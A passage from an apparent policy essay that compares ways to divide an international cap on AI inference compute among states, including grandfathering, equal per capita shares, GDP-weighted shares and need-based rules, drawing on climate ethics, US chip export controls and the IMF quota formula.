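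Knight treats past use as one reason among several, and stronger reasons can outweigh it. The claims of poor countries nearly always do, so past use matters mainly for dividing what is left among rich countries. It could strengthen the United States' claim against Germany or Japan, but hardly against Nigeria.

Knight's argument also depends on how much people have come to rely on what they would lose. Australians built suburbs around the car over several generations. By contrast, Stanford HAI found that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the stock is less than a year old. Some firms and hospitals have quickly reorganized their work around AI, and a sudden cut would hurt them. But few people have built their lives around the amount of AI available today, since there was far less of it a year ago.

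Rudolf Schuessler's *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017) rejects Bovens's argument and offers what it considers a better one, based on bad luck. As Kamminga explains it, rich countries already depended on fossil fuels when they learned about global warming around 1990, so they deserve time to adapt. AI companies have less of an excuse, because researchers were warning of the dangers of advanced AI well before these companies built most of their present capacity, and anyone who builds after governments start discussing a cap is taking a known risk.

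Critics in climate policy question whether past use should count at all. One study had included grandfathering among five approaches to equity, partly because many rich countries implicitly followed it. Kartha and colleagues replied that this made it a political position, not a principle of fairness. Dooley and colleagues add that grandfathering contradicts the duty to protect the vulnerable, and that the word comes from laws passed after the American Civil War to undermine equal voting rights. Neither paper answers Knight's argument about adjustment costs, which seems sound but supports only a period of adjustment for heavy users, not a permanent share.

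However, temporary advantages can last a long time. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed stricter standards on new power plants than on existing ones. This made old plants more valuable and gave their owners a strong incentive to defend the exemption. Some plants that had seemed close to retirement in 1970 were still running 45 years later. A treaty that grandfathered compute for a few years would need to set the end date at the start.

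### Are chips different from emissions?

The case for grandfathering is stronger for chips than for carbon emissions, partly because past inference doesn't reduce what is left for other states. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so past emissions have used up part of a limited budget. Schuessler compares heavy emitters to fast eaters who finish their fair share of a cake while others have barely started, which doesn't entitle them to a larger piece. With inference, this year's cap is the same size however much AI the United States ran last year. A state's heavy past use may still have contributed to the danger that made a cap necessary.

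The owners also paid for their chips, whereas nobody paid for the atmosphere. In a related argument about fossil fuels, Kamminga says that oil was of little use until people invented drilling and engines, so the societies that turned it into a resource have a special claim to use it. This reasoning fits AI compute better than oil, because people designed, manufactured and bought every unit of it.

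But the inventors and manufacturers are not all in the states that would receive the largest shares. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Grandfathering by location would give Taiwan no credit for this. The buyers are mostly companies. If Microsoft's spending on chips in Ireland creates a claim, that claim belongs to Microsoft and doesn't obviously pass to either the United States or Ireland.

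The people who rely on the chips may live in yet another country. A Kenyan hospital that depends on a model running in Virginia has the same interest in continued service as an American one. Counting use by the chips' location would add that hospital's past use to the American share.

Lockean arguments also assume that latecomers were free to take a share while plenty was available. This is only partly true of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China's present share reflects American policy as well as Chinese choices. China could fairly object to a rule that made the effect of those controls permanent. Many African governments faced no such ban, but they lacked the money and electricity to build large data centers.

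Finally, buying a chip doesn't give the owner a permanent right to a fraction of the world's AI. A cap would let owners keep their chips but limit how many they could run. If it forced them to idle hardware they had bought in good faith, they could reasonably claim compensation, perhaps in cash or in extra permits for the few years the hardware lasts. The scarcity rent, however, would come from the treaty rather than from any company's investment. The owners' spending on chips therefore supports a gradual start, but it doesn't justify giving their governments the same share decades later.

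### Who would gain and who would lose

The United States would do very well, and its main worry would be the size of the cap. It would keep 72% of the world's permitted compute with 4% of the world's people, and the cap would protect it from competitors who might otherwise catch up.

China is an incumbent too, but grandfathering suits it much less. Its 10% share would be well below its 17% of the world's population and its similar share of economic output. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. To get credit for them, China would have to declare hardware that American rules barred it from buying, and the United States would have to agree to reward the smuggling. Without them, China's share would drop to around 7%.

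Fixing shares now would hurt states that are still building. Epoch AI listed a cluster planned by the Indian company Reliance, due for completion in 2027, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That project alone would exceed India's allowance of 800,000. The same list includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, with a very rough estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents. The six Gulf states together would have permits for 4% of that capacity.

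By the Federal Reserve's figures, the United States had 83% of known cluster capacity outside China in July 2025. If companies completed every project then planned through 2030, the U.S. share would fall to 54%, while the share held by countries other than the United States, China and the members of the European Union would rise from 12% to 43%. Many of these projects will shrink or never happen. But governments counting on them would see a 2026 base year as a way to stop their countries from catching up, and would have good reason to delay an agreement until their data centers were running.

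The poorest states would get almost nothing. Sub-Saharan Africa's 80,000 permits would have to serve about 1.3 billion people, and would not be enough to run the 100,000-unit data center in the earlier Malaysian example. More efficient chips would stretch this allowance, but also everyone else's. A government offered so few permits would lose very little by refusing to sign, and outside the agreement it could host data centers for companies that had run out of permits at home.

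## What if every person, or every state, counts equally?

The equal per capita rule needs a census of people instead of a census of chips:

state's share = state's population ÷ world's population

Under a cap of 40 million H100-equivalents, each state would receive about 4.9 permits per 1,000 residents. The table below compares this allocation with grandfathering.

| Group | Present share (%) | Equal per capita share (%) | Change (percentage points) | Allowance (H100-equivalents) | Multiple of grandfathered allowance |
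|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4.2 | −67.8 | 1.7 million | 0.06 |
| China | 10 | 17.2 | +7.2 | 6.9 million | 1.7 |
| European Union | 3 | 5.5 | +2.5 | 2.2 million | 1.8 |
| India | 2 | 17.8 | +15.8 | 7.1 million | 8.9 |
| Gulf states | 2 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 280,000 | 0.35 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.2 | 15.5 | +15.3 | 6.2 million | 78 |
| Rest of the world | 10.8 | 39.1 | +28.3 | 15.6 million | 3.6 |

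Of the two largest incumbents, the United States would lose 94% of its grandfathered allowance under this rule, while China would gain almost three million permits. Sub-Saharan Africa's 78-fold gain depends on an assumed figure for its current compute, but the gain would still be 39-fold if the region had twice that much.

The European Union would gain a million permits because it has so little compute today, even though its output per person is more than three times the world average, so this is not simply a transfer from rich to poor. Small states that host data centers for their neighbors would do badly. Singapore, with about six million people, would get roughly 29,000 permits, less than a third of what the Malaysian data center in the earlier example needs.

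### The argument from a shared resource

The case for equal shares comes mostly from climate policy. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organization, published a ranking of countries' contributions to global warming that put India, China and Brazil near the top. Oceans and forests absorb part of what the world emits, and the institute credited each country with a share of that absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest emitters got the biggest credit.

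Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, attacked this method in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They divided the absorption in proportion to population instead, which put India and China within their shares. They also objected to treating methane from a poor farmer's rice field the same as carbon dioxide from cars in rich countries.

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known version of the argument in *One World* (2002). He imagines a village where everyone pours waste down one giant sink. While the sink drains freely, nobody has to ask how much the neighbors are using. Once it starts to overflow, the villagers have to divide its capacity, and Singer asks why any of them should have a greater claim than the rest. Nobody made the sink, so nobody can claim to have earned a larger share through work. Singer also considers other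 principles, including one that would count rich countries' past emissions against them, but he favors equal shares partly because they are simple enough to serve as a political compromise.

Many writers on climate ethics have favored equal shares. Sinden (2010), a law professor, calls them the "unremarkable conclusion" of anyone who thinks seriously about how to divide the atmosphere's capacity.

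If the argument applies to AI, the starting point is more unequal than it was for greenhouse gas emissions. An essay from BBVA OpenMind put the United States at about 25% of the world's emissions with less than 5% of the world's population, or roughly five times an equal per-person share. The United States now has about 17 times an equal per-person share of AI compute.

### Is permission to run chips a common resource?

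Unlike Singer's sink, chips have owners who paid for them, but a treaty would divide permits for inference, not the chips themselves. Taxi licenses are similar. A driver who owns a car has a good claim to the car, but a taxi license is valuable only because the city limits how many it issues, and owning a car doesn't show who should get that value.

The same distinction applies in the earlier example between the $2 an hour it costs to run a chip and the $3 of scarcity rent. Under an equal per capita rule, owners could still charge the $2, but the $3 would go to whichever state supplied the permit. The United States' annual rent would fall from about $750 billion under grandfathering to about $44 billion.

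An owner might answer that the treaty creates nothing, because anyone could run a chip without permission before the cap, and a permit only returns part of that freedom. This is true, but power companies could say the same about emissions. Every state gives up some freedom under a cap, including the freedom to build data centers later, and that loss doesn't by itself show how to divide what remains.

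There are two better reasons for doubt. First, states would contribute very unequally to the scarcity. At the start, most of the restraint would come from the United States, while a country that could not have built a large data center anyway would give up little by promising not to. Second, some of the rent would come from developers' work, because users will pay more for better models. If an American developer doubled the usefulness of its model, users might pay $8 an hour instead of $5, and the rent on every permit would double to $6.

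The danger that justifies a cap is probably a firmer basis for equal shares than common ownership. States would accept a limit because too much AI activity threatened everyone, including people who own no chips and rarely use a model. The activity the treaty still allowed would carry some of that risk. People in Nigeria could reasonably object to bearing it while Americans took most of the benefit, and having built the machines first is a weak justification for that arrangement.

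So Singer's argument partly applies to AI inference. It supports an equal claim to the permits as a starting point, which a state could challenge by showing that it had contributed more or needed more. It doesn't support any claim to the chips or the models that run on them.

### Would equal shares help the people they are meant to help?

Some critics object that equal shares do too little for the poor or ask too much of the rich. The law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein make both objections in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009). They conclude that the rule balances welfare, fairness and feasibility poorly, and that insisting on it might prevent a climate treaty.

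In *Justice and Climate Change*, Posner and Sunstein accept that equal shares would do much more for poor people than shares based on existing emissions, and they don't defend grandfathering as fairer. But they think population is a crude guide to who needs help, and would rather send aid directly to poor countries or poor people. The table supports their criticism, since dividing permits by population would give the European Union another million even though it is rich. However, aid depends on rich countries' annual budgets, and their governments often cut it. A permit guaranteed by treaty would be harder to take back.

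Equal shares also ignore differences in what people need. In climate policy the usual example is heating, because a family in a cold country has to burn more fuel to be equally comfortable. Language could have a similar effect on AI. Models usually break text in Burmese or Amharic into many more tokens than the same text in English, so speakers of those languages would get fewer answers from the same amount of compute. The usual objection to adjusting for need is that every state can claim a special need, and negotiators may never finish weighing the claims. That is a good reason to start from equality, but it doesn't show that negotiators should ignore large, measurable differences.

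Another problem is that a treaty would give the permits to governments rather than to individuals. *Close Examination of the Principle of Global Per-Capita Allocation* (2013) describes how countries in a carbon market receive permits and then allocate or sell them to firms. At the earlier prices, an equal share would be worth about $130 per person a year, and India's government would control permits worth almost $190 billion. It could sell them and spend the money on schools and clinics, or give them to a few well-connected companies. Posner and Sunstein doubt that governments would reliably pass the benefits on.

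Under any national quota, a government might waste its people's share. Under a grandfathered quota, for example, American cloud providers might keep the rent. The treaty could require governments to publish who receives permits, or to pay out some of the proceeds as equal dividends, though many governments would resist such conditions as interference. Still, the risk of waste seems a poor reason to give a people's share to a richer country.

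Simon Caney, who also rejects grandfathering, raises a deeper objection in *Just Emissions* (2012). People want emissions only for the warmth, food and transport that come with them, and they can get some of these in other ways. Caney therefore argues that it makes little sense to divide emissions equally while ignoring inequalities in what else people have. Someone with little money and no clean energy may have a claim to more than an equal share.

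The same is true of compute. A person with a family doctor nearby loses less from a cut in AI medical advice than a person whose nearest clinic is a day's walk away. Richard Starkey's 2011 paper also found that arguments from common ownership fail to establish equal shares. Three siblings who jointly own a house don't have to divide the floor space into exact thirds, particularly if one of them uses a wheelchair.

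Defenders of equal shares can accept much of this and still want the rule. No international body divides all of the world's goods together, so negotiators on an AI treaty can divide only AI inference. If the negotiators depart from equality, though, Caney's reasoning usually supports giving poor countries more, so it does not help the United States defend a 72% share.

### Which year's population?

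Population is a much steadier basis for shares than compute. By the Federal Reserve's figures, moving the base date by one year could change China's grandfathered share by nine percentage points. China's share of the world's population changes by only about 0.2 points a year. A government also can't double its population during negotiations to get a larger share.

The choice of population year would matter a great deal over decades. The United Nations projects that sub-Saharan Africa will have roughly 2.1 billion of the world's 9.7 billion or so people in 2050, and China fewer than 1.3 billion. If the cap stayed at 40 million permits and states kept shares based on 2025 populations, sub-Saharan Africa would have 3 permits per 1,000 people in 2050 and China about 5.5. If shares were updated to 2050 populations, both would have 4.1.

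Fixed shares would therefore stop being equal, and the losers would mostly be poor countries with young populations. Supporters of fixed population figures in climate policy worry that updating them rewards population growth. This concern seems minor for AI permits, because an extra $130 a year for their government would lead few couples to have a child.

A more realistic worry is that governments would inflate their population counts. Reporting an extra million people would get a state about 4,900 more permits, worth almost $130 million a year at the earlier prices. Some countries' figures are also hard to check, such as those of Nigeria, which last held a census in 2006.

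Singer suggested using United Nations population projections for a future date. A country with many young people would get credit for growth that is almost certain to happen, but it would gain nothing by growing faster than expected. For AI, updating the shares every five years with independent estimates would probably be enough. Populations change little in five years, while AI changes so much that governments would likely reopen the whole treaty before a fixed population figure had done much harm.

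### Permits without power or chips

If a cap with equal per capita shares took effect tomorrow and counted compute by location, the United States would have to switch off about 30 million of its roughly 32 million H100-equivalents. Most other countries would have more permits than chips and couldn't use the extra permits. Together, the groups in the table could run only about 13 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so two-thirds of the cap would go unused until chips moved or states sold their spare permits.

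Building enough data centers to use the permits at home would be slow and expensive. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, Nigeria's allowance of about 1.1 million units would need 1.1 gigawatts around the clock, roughly a quarter of what the national grid usually delivers to more than 200 million people. At $2 per unit per hour, using all of sub-Saharan Africa's 6.2 million permits would cost about $109 billion a year, more than 5% of the region's economic output.

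Even fairly rich countries may leave large allowances unused for a while. When the United States limited Poland to about 50,000 advanced chips in January 2025, Polish government sources said the country was using less than 10% of that limit, according to Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025). Poland's use has probably grown a lot since then.

Money and electricity may not be enough, because the countries that control the supply of chips can refuse to sell them. Indonesia would have about 1.4 million permits under the equal per capita rule, but since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed an American license to send advanced AI chips there. The same rule covers Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies, as Morrison Foerster explains. Equal rights to run chips would mean much less if one government could still decide who could buy them.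 A treaty would probably need to include a right to buy chips, or at least to use foreign ones.

Counting by user would solve much of this problem. A data center in Virginia could keep serving people in India, and India would supply the permits for their use. India wouldn't have to build power plants first, and the American owner wouldn't have to scrap working machines. The rule would limit how much AI each population used, which is closer to what Singer's argument is about.

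Some of the gap would remain. Fewer than half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa use the internet, and many of those who do can't afford much AI service. Their countries would still depend on foreign companies, which could raise prices or cut off service in a dispute. A government might sensibly use some of its permits at home for hospitals and public services, even if foreign data centers were cheaper.

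### Equal shares for states

Equality could also mean equality among states, as in the United Nations General Assembly, where every member has one vote. The formula is even simpler:

state's share = 1 ÷ number of states

If 193 member states shared the cap equally, each would get about 0.5% of it, or 207,000 H100-equivalents. The United States, China and India would each get that amount, while the European Union's 27 members would together get 5.6 million. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have some 20 H100-equivalents per person, and India would have one for every 7,000 people.

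It is hard to find a good moral argument for giving every state an equal share. Equal votes protect a small state from having others make its decisions, but a small state doesn't need as much AI as a large one to educate its children or run its hospitals. The rule would also reward countries for splitting up, since two halves would get twice the original allowance.

A modest minimum for each state is easier to defend, because every government has some needs that don't shrink in proportion to its population, such as protecting its computer networks. Guaranteeing 1,000 permits to each of the 193 members would use less than 0.5% of the cap. It would give Tuvalu far more than the 50 or so permits it would receive under the equal per capita rule.

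### The American chip limits of 2025

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, set the same default limit on advanced chips for most countries. It was an export control, not a treaty, and it limited chip purchases rather than inference. But it is the closest any government has come to assigning national amounts of AI compute.

The framework put countries in three tiers. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy without restriction. Arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused, and all others got the default limit. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Somalia among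 the embargoed countries, along with China and Russia.

That limit was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the limit equaled about 50,000 H100s. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text, shows that the limit was cumulative for 2025 to 2027 and excluded chips exported before 2025. Once a country reached its limit, officials would normally refuse further licenses.

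The default allowance did not depend on population. Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) noted that Poland was in the same group as Mongolia and Nigeria, and IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an Indian analysis, noted that Singapore and Yemen had the same base allowance. India and Malta also had the same allowance, which amounted to about one chip for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India.

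In practice the limits were more flexible than they looked:

- A government that signed an agreement with the United States on export controls and security could double its limit to about 100,000 chips.
- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and didn't count against the limit.
- An approved company from any country outside the embargoed group could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.
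- Approved companies from the allied countries could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI capacity in a restricted country.

*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, confirms that approved companies' chips did not count toward the country's limit. A single approved firm could therefore bring in more than six times its country's default amount. This would have favored large economies with companies able to meet the security requirements, so the actual limits would have been much less equal than the default ones.

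The reactions were hostile, especially in Europe. The rule exempted ten members of the European Union and restricted the other 17, including Portugal and Poland. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* responded that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament complained that the tiers divided the single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish research institute PISM, warned that the rule could discourage leading foreign companies from building data centers in countries like Poland.

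Poland complained even though its limit was at least ten times what it was using. Polish officials had reason to worry about future growth, but being in a lower tier than Germany seems to have mattered at least as much. Negotiators on a cap should expect governments to compare their treatment with their neighbors', even when their allowances are generous.

Chip companies objected to any limits. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", eeNews Europe reported in *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions*, and the main American semiconductor trade association also protested. In May 2025, when companies would have had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The country limits never took practical effect, so there is no record of how they would have worked. Their failure is also weak evidence of whether states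 would accept equal shares in a treaty, since the exporters wanted no limits and the Europeans wanted an exemption.

The promised replacement was slow to arrive. The government turned to promoting sales through an American AI Exports Program (Federal Register, 2025). In March 2026 it drafted a rule that would have required licenses for foreign buyers worldwide. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) called it "diffusion 2.0". The Commerce Department withdrew the draft that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

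Most of the framework formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the new rule on remote access removed it. That rule sets no national limits. It requires a license for a data center once the center supplies companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents.

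## What if shares follow economic output?

States could also divide the cap by economic output. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and the formula is:

state's share = state's GDP ÷ world GDP

Economists compare countries' GDP either by converting output into dollars at market exchange rates or by using purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in prices. If a haircut costs $25 in Chicago and the equivalent of $5 in Delhi, the Chicago haircut counts as five times as much output at market rates but about the same amount under PPP.

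The *World Economic Outlook* (2026) from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP. The table uses approximate 2025 shares of each measure to divide a cap of 40 million H100-equivalents.

| Group | GDP share, market rates (%) | GDP share, PPP (%) | Allowance, market rates | Allowance, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.1 | 14.7 | 10.4 million | 5.9 million |
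| China | 16.6 | 19.6 | 6.6 million | 7.8 million |
| European Union | 18.0 | 14.1 | 7.2 million | 5.6 million |
| India | 3.5 | 8.4 | 1.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Gulf states | 2.0 | 2.2 | 800,000 | 880,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.7 | 3.3 | 680,000 | 1.3 million |
| Rest of the world | 32.1 | 37.7 | 12.8 million | 15.1 million |

At market exchange rates, the European Union would get six times its grandfathered allowance and more than three times its equal per capita allowance. The United States would keep about a third of its grandfathered allowance at market rates and a fifth at PPP, but either would be far more than its equal per capita allowance. China would get slightly less than its equal per capita allowance at market rates, and more at PPP than under any other rule considered so far.

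### Market rates or purchasing power?

The choice of measure matters most to large middle-income countries, where prices are low and total output is high. India's allowance would be 2.4 times as large at PPP as at market rates. At the scarcity rent of $3 an hour used earlier, the extra two million permits would be worth about $50 billion a year. Indonesia's share would rise from about 1.2% to 2.4%. The measure also determines which economy ranks first. In 2026 the United States leads China by $11.2 trillion at market rates, while China leads by $11.7 trillion at PPP, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026).

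*A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) found that GDP was higher at PPP than at market rates in 142 of the IMF's 190 member countries. Wages are lower in poor countries, so services that are hard to export, such as haircuts and school lessons, are cheap there. Market rates therefore understate how much of this work people there do.

Market exchange rates also move for reasons unrelated to production. The annexes to the IMF's *Quota Formula* mention currency speculation, monetary policy and official intervention. If the rupee fell by 10% against other currencies, India would lose about 140,000 permits with no change in its output. Statistics Times, using forecasts from October 2025, showed India about to overtake Japan as the world's fourth-largest economy. Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026* reports newer IMF figures that put India sixth,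 probably in part because the rupee weakened.

GDP at market rates is a better guide to how many AI chips a country can afford, because companies buy them at world prices, while GDP at PPP better reflects how much teaching, nursing and office work AI could help with there. Since the permits are for using AI, PPP seems the more suitable measure. Rich countries would have reason to disagree, because it would generally give them smaller shares.

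### Demand and the ability to pay

The main argument for a GDP-weighted rule is that output roughly tracks demand for AI services. A larger economy has more offices, laboratories and hospitals that could use AI, and more customers who can pay for it. The location of chips is a poor test of that link, because many Europeans use models that run on American chips. Inference counted by the user's country would probably follow GDP more closely.

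States could also afford to use the permits they received. At $2 per unit per hour, running a full allowance would cost every state about 0.6% of its market-rate GDP, because permits would be proportional to GDP. Under the equal per capita rule, the cost for sub-Saharan Africa would be more than 5%. Europe would still need several years to build enough data centers, because its permits would cover more than three times the capacity it expects to have by the end of 2026.

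Dividing the cap by GDP would cause less disruption than equal per capita shares, but still a great deal. Compared with grandfathering, dividing by population would move 69% of the cap among the seven groups, while dividing by GDP would move 57% at PPP and 46% at market rates. Even at market rates, American operators would have to idle about two-thirds of their chips or obtain foreign permits for them.

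One objection to this rule is that it gives the most permits per person to the richest countries. If output is measured at market exchange rates, the United States would get about 30 permits per 1,000 people and India about one. This is much less unequal than grandfathering, where the ratio was 150 to 1, and measuring output at purchasing power parity would reduce the gap further, to about 7 to 1. But at market rates, the scarcity rent would still come to roughly $800 a year for each American and $14 for each person in sub-Saharan Africa.

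GDP is a good measure of what a state can pay, but not of how much it would benefit from a larger share. An IMF staff paper calls GDP at market rates the principal measure of a member's "capacity to provide resources", so it is a sensible basis for deciding what states should contribute. Using it to allocate permits would instead give the most to the states most able to contribute. A bank that drafts marketing emails with AI may be able to pay more for a permit than a rural clinic that reads X-rays with it, but the clinic's patients would probably gain more. A treaty could partly answer this objection by charging states for their permits and spending the money in poor countries.

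GDP can also misrepresent a country's real economy. Ireland's GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. AI companies could do the same with their models. A GDP-weighted rule would give the host country more permits for an accounting change like this.

### Fixed or updated figures

GDP changes slowly, so the base year would matter much less than it does for compute. Over decades, though, differences in growth add up. Suppose a cap of 10 million permits covers two economies. Economy A has an output of 80 and grows by 2% a year, while Economy B has an output of 20 and grows by 6%.

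| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's output | 80 | 97.5 | 118.9 |
| B's output | 20 | 35.8 | 64.1 |
| B's permits with fixed shares | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| B's permits with updated shares | 2 million | 2.7 million | 3.5 million |

With fixed shares, B would have to run an economy more than three times as large on the same number of permits. Fast-growing countries such as India and Vietnam would want shares updated regularly. So would China, whose economy is growing by about 4.2% in 2026, compared with 2.1% for the United States, according to Statistics Times. If those rates continued for ten years, with exchange rates and relative prices steady, China's market-rate allowance would rise from 64% of the American one to 78%.

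Changes in exchange rates and prices can reduce a fast-growing economy's share of world output. China's share at market rates fell from about 18% in 2021 to under 17% in 2025, even though its real growth was faster than the world's in most of those years. A government that accepted updating because its economy was growing quickly could therefore lose permits, so the choice between market rates and PPP matters at every update.

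If AI raises output, updating the shares could favor states that already have many permits, since they may grow faster and then qualify for still more. This effect is limited because a GDP-weighted rule starts every state with the same number of permits per dollar of GDP. If each permit added the same amount to output everywhere, the permits would raise every state's GDP by the same percentage and leave the shares unchanged.

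But a country with reliable electricity, good digital records and many software engineers would probably get more from each permit. Suppose AI adds 1.5 percentage points to A's annual growth and only 0.5 points to B's. After 20 years B would have 31% of the permits instead of 35%. If B's growth without AI were 2%, the same as A's, its share would fall from 20% to 17%. Updating would still help a poor economy that was catching up quickly, but one growing slowly could lose permits at each review. A transition period that let incumbents keep extra permits for several years would add to these losses, because incumbents could use the permits to raise the GDP that determined their later shares.

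### The IMF's quota formula

The IMF has used formulas based partly on output since its founding. Each member has a quota, which sets how much it pays in, guides how much it can borrow and largely determines its votes. The current formula dates from 2008. Colodenco and colleagues give it as:

calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the world total. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, which indicates how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are official holdings such as foreign currency and gold. The exponent slightly narrows the gap between large and small countries, so a country whose score is 1,000 times another's gets a share about 700 times as large. IMF staff then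 rescale the results to add up to 100%.

The IMF's quota formula uses a three-year average of GDP, which smooths out some of the swings in exchange rates, and gives GDP at market exchange rates a weight of 60% and GDP at PPP 40%. Applied to the AI cap, the same blend would give the United States 21.5%, China 17.8% and India 5.5%. Negotiators could easily borrow this compromise, but they would have less use for the formula's other variables. Openness in particular favors trading and financial centers, and Luxembourg and Ireland are among the countries whose quotas would rise most if the IMF followed its formula exactly.

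The IMF doesn't follow it exactly, as Colodenco and colleagues' comparison of calculated and actual shares makes clear.

| Members | Share under the formula (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.8 | 17.4 |
| China | 14.6 | 6.4 |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 22.1 | 26.5 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.7 | 3.5 |

China has less than half the share that the formula implies, and India's share is 0.9 percentage points below its calculated level. But if shares followed the formula, developing countries other than China would together lose a quarter of a percentage point, and sub-Saharan Africa would lose almost a quarter of its present share. The region would have similar reasons to be wary of an output rule for AI that had no minimum share or adjustment for poverty.

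Politics has influenced the formula from the beginning. Colodenco and colleagues report that in 1944 its designers chose variables and weights to produce the shares the major powers had already agreed on. Changing the shares today takes 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.5%, so it can block any change. Applying the current formula would cut its voting power to about 14% and end that veto.

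### A formula that doesn't move shares

In December 2023 the IMF's members finished a review that raised every quota by 50%. The IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) explains that members disagreed about the formula and how to realign the shares, so the increase was proportional to existing quotas and no member's share changed. Business Day's *IMF executive board approves plan for 50% increase in quota funding* (2023) reports that the plan largely followed an American proposal that put off larger shareholdings for countries such as China and India.

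Members asked for possible approaches to realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025. So far they have agreed only on general principles. The principles the IMF (2026) published in April call for shares to reflect countries' positions in the world economy, but also for "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The next review is due to end in 2028, according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. Meanwhile, IMF staff continue to update the formula's inputs, which the IMF (2025) extended through 2023.

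Even the 50% increase had not taken effect by mid-October 2026. It needs written consent from members with at least 85% of quotas (the IMF's *16th General Review of Quotas*), so it can't proceed without the United States. In April, Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026) reported that the US Congress had yet to approve it. At an October meeting in Bangkok, the governor of China's central bank urged the remaining countries to approve the increase and called for a timetable for the new formula (TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*).

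IMF quota shares can change. *Reimagining the IMF*, a paper that argues for larger African quotas, notes that the 2010 review doubled quotas and reallocated some shares. The change didn't take effect until 2016, after a long delay in Congress. Most changes come when members increase the total, so a country's share can rise without its rivals' quotas falling in absolute terms. Increasing the total gives the IMF more to lend, but in an AI treaty it would mean raising the cap.

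United Nations dues have followed economic change much more closely. The General Assembly revises them every three years using a formula based mainly on national income, and China's share rose from about 1% in 2000 to 20% in 2025. Other governments can more easily accept a rival's growing share when it means the rival pays more. A larger AI share would be a benefit, so states that already hold large shares would probably resist updates, as they have at the IMF.

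When IMF members disagree about shares, the shares stay the same. An AI treaty could make resistance harder by having independent statisticians recalculate the shares every five years, with the new shares taking effect automatically unless a large majority voted to stop them. It could also limit how much any state's share changed at each review. If the limit were two percentage points, a state due to go from 10% to 16% would get there in 15 years. Incumbents would still have to accept the automatic rule when they signed, but no single government could block later changes.

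## Can shares be set by need?

A need-based rule would try to measure what people lack, which population and economic output don't. But "need" can mean at least three things. It can mean an unmet basic need, as in a village where children can't read and AI tutoring might help. It can mean demand, as when a bank in Frankfurt has a use for a thousand more AI agents and can pay for them. It can also mean a lack of alternatives to AI, as when a town has no doctor to give medical advice.

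Need can mean demand, unmet basic needs, or a lack of alternatives to AI, and these meanings favor different states. Demand is highest in rich states, while unmet basic needs are greatest in poor ones. Poor states usually have fewer alternatives too, but Cuba is poor and has more doctors per person than almost any other country.

### Subsistence and luxury

The best-known argument for putting need first comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Some economists wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions wherever cuts cost least. Shue objected that this ignores what the emissions are for. It might be cheaper to stop a poor family burning fuel to cook than to stop a rich one driving a sports car, but the poor family needs to eat. According to *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, Shue distinguished subsistence emissions from luxury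 emissions to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from markets in emission permits, which might price them out of energy altogether.

A binding cap on inference could price people out in the same way, because it would make compute more expensive. A treaty that followed Shue would protect essential uses, such as those of a rural clinic, before dividing up the rest of the cap.

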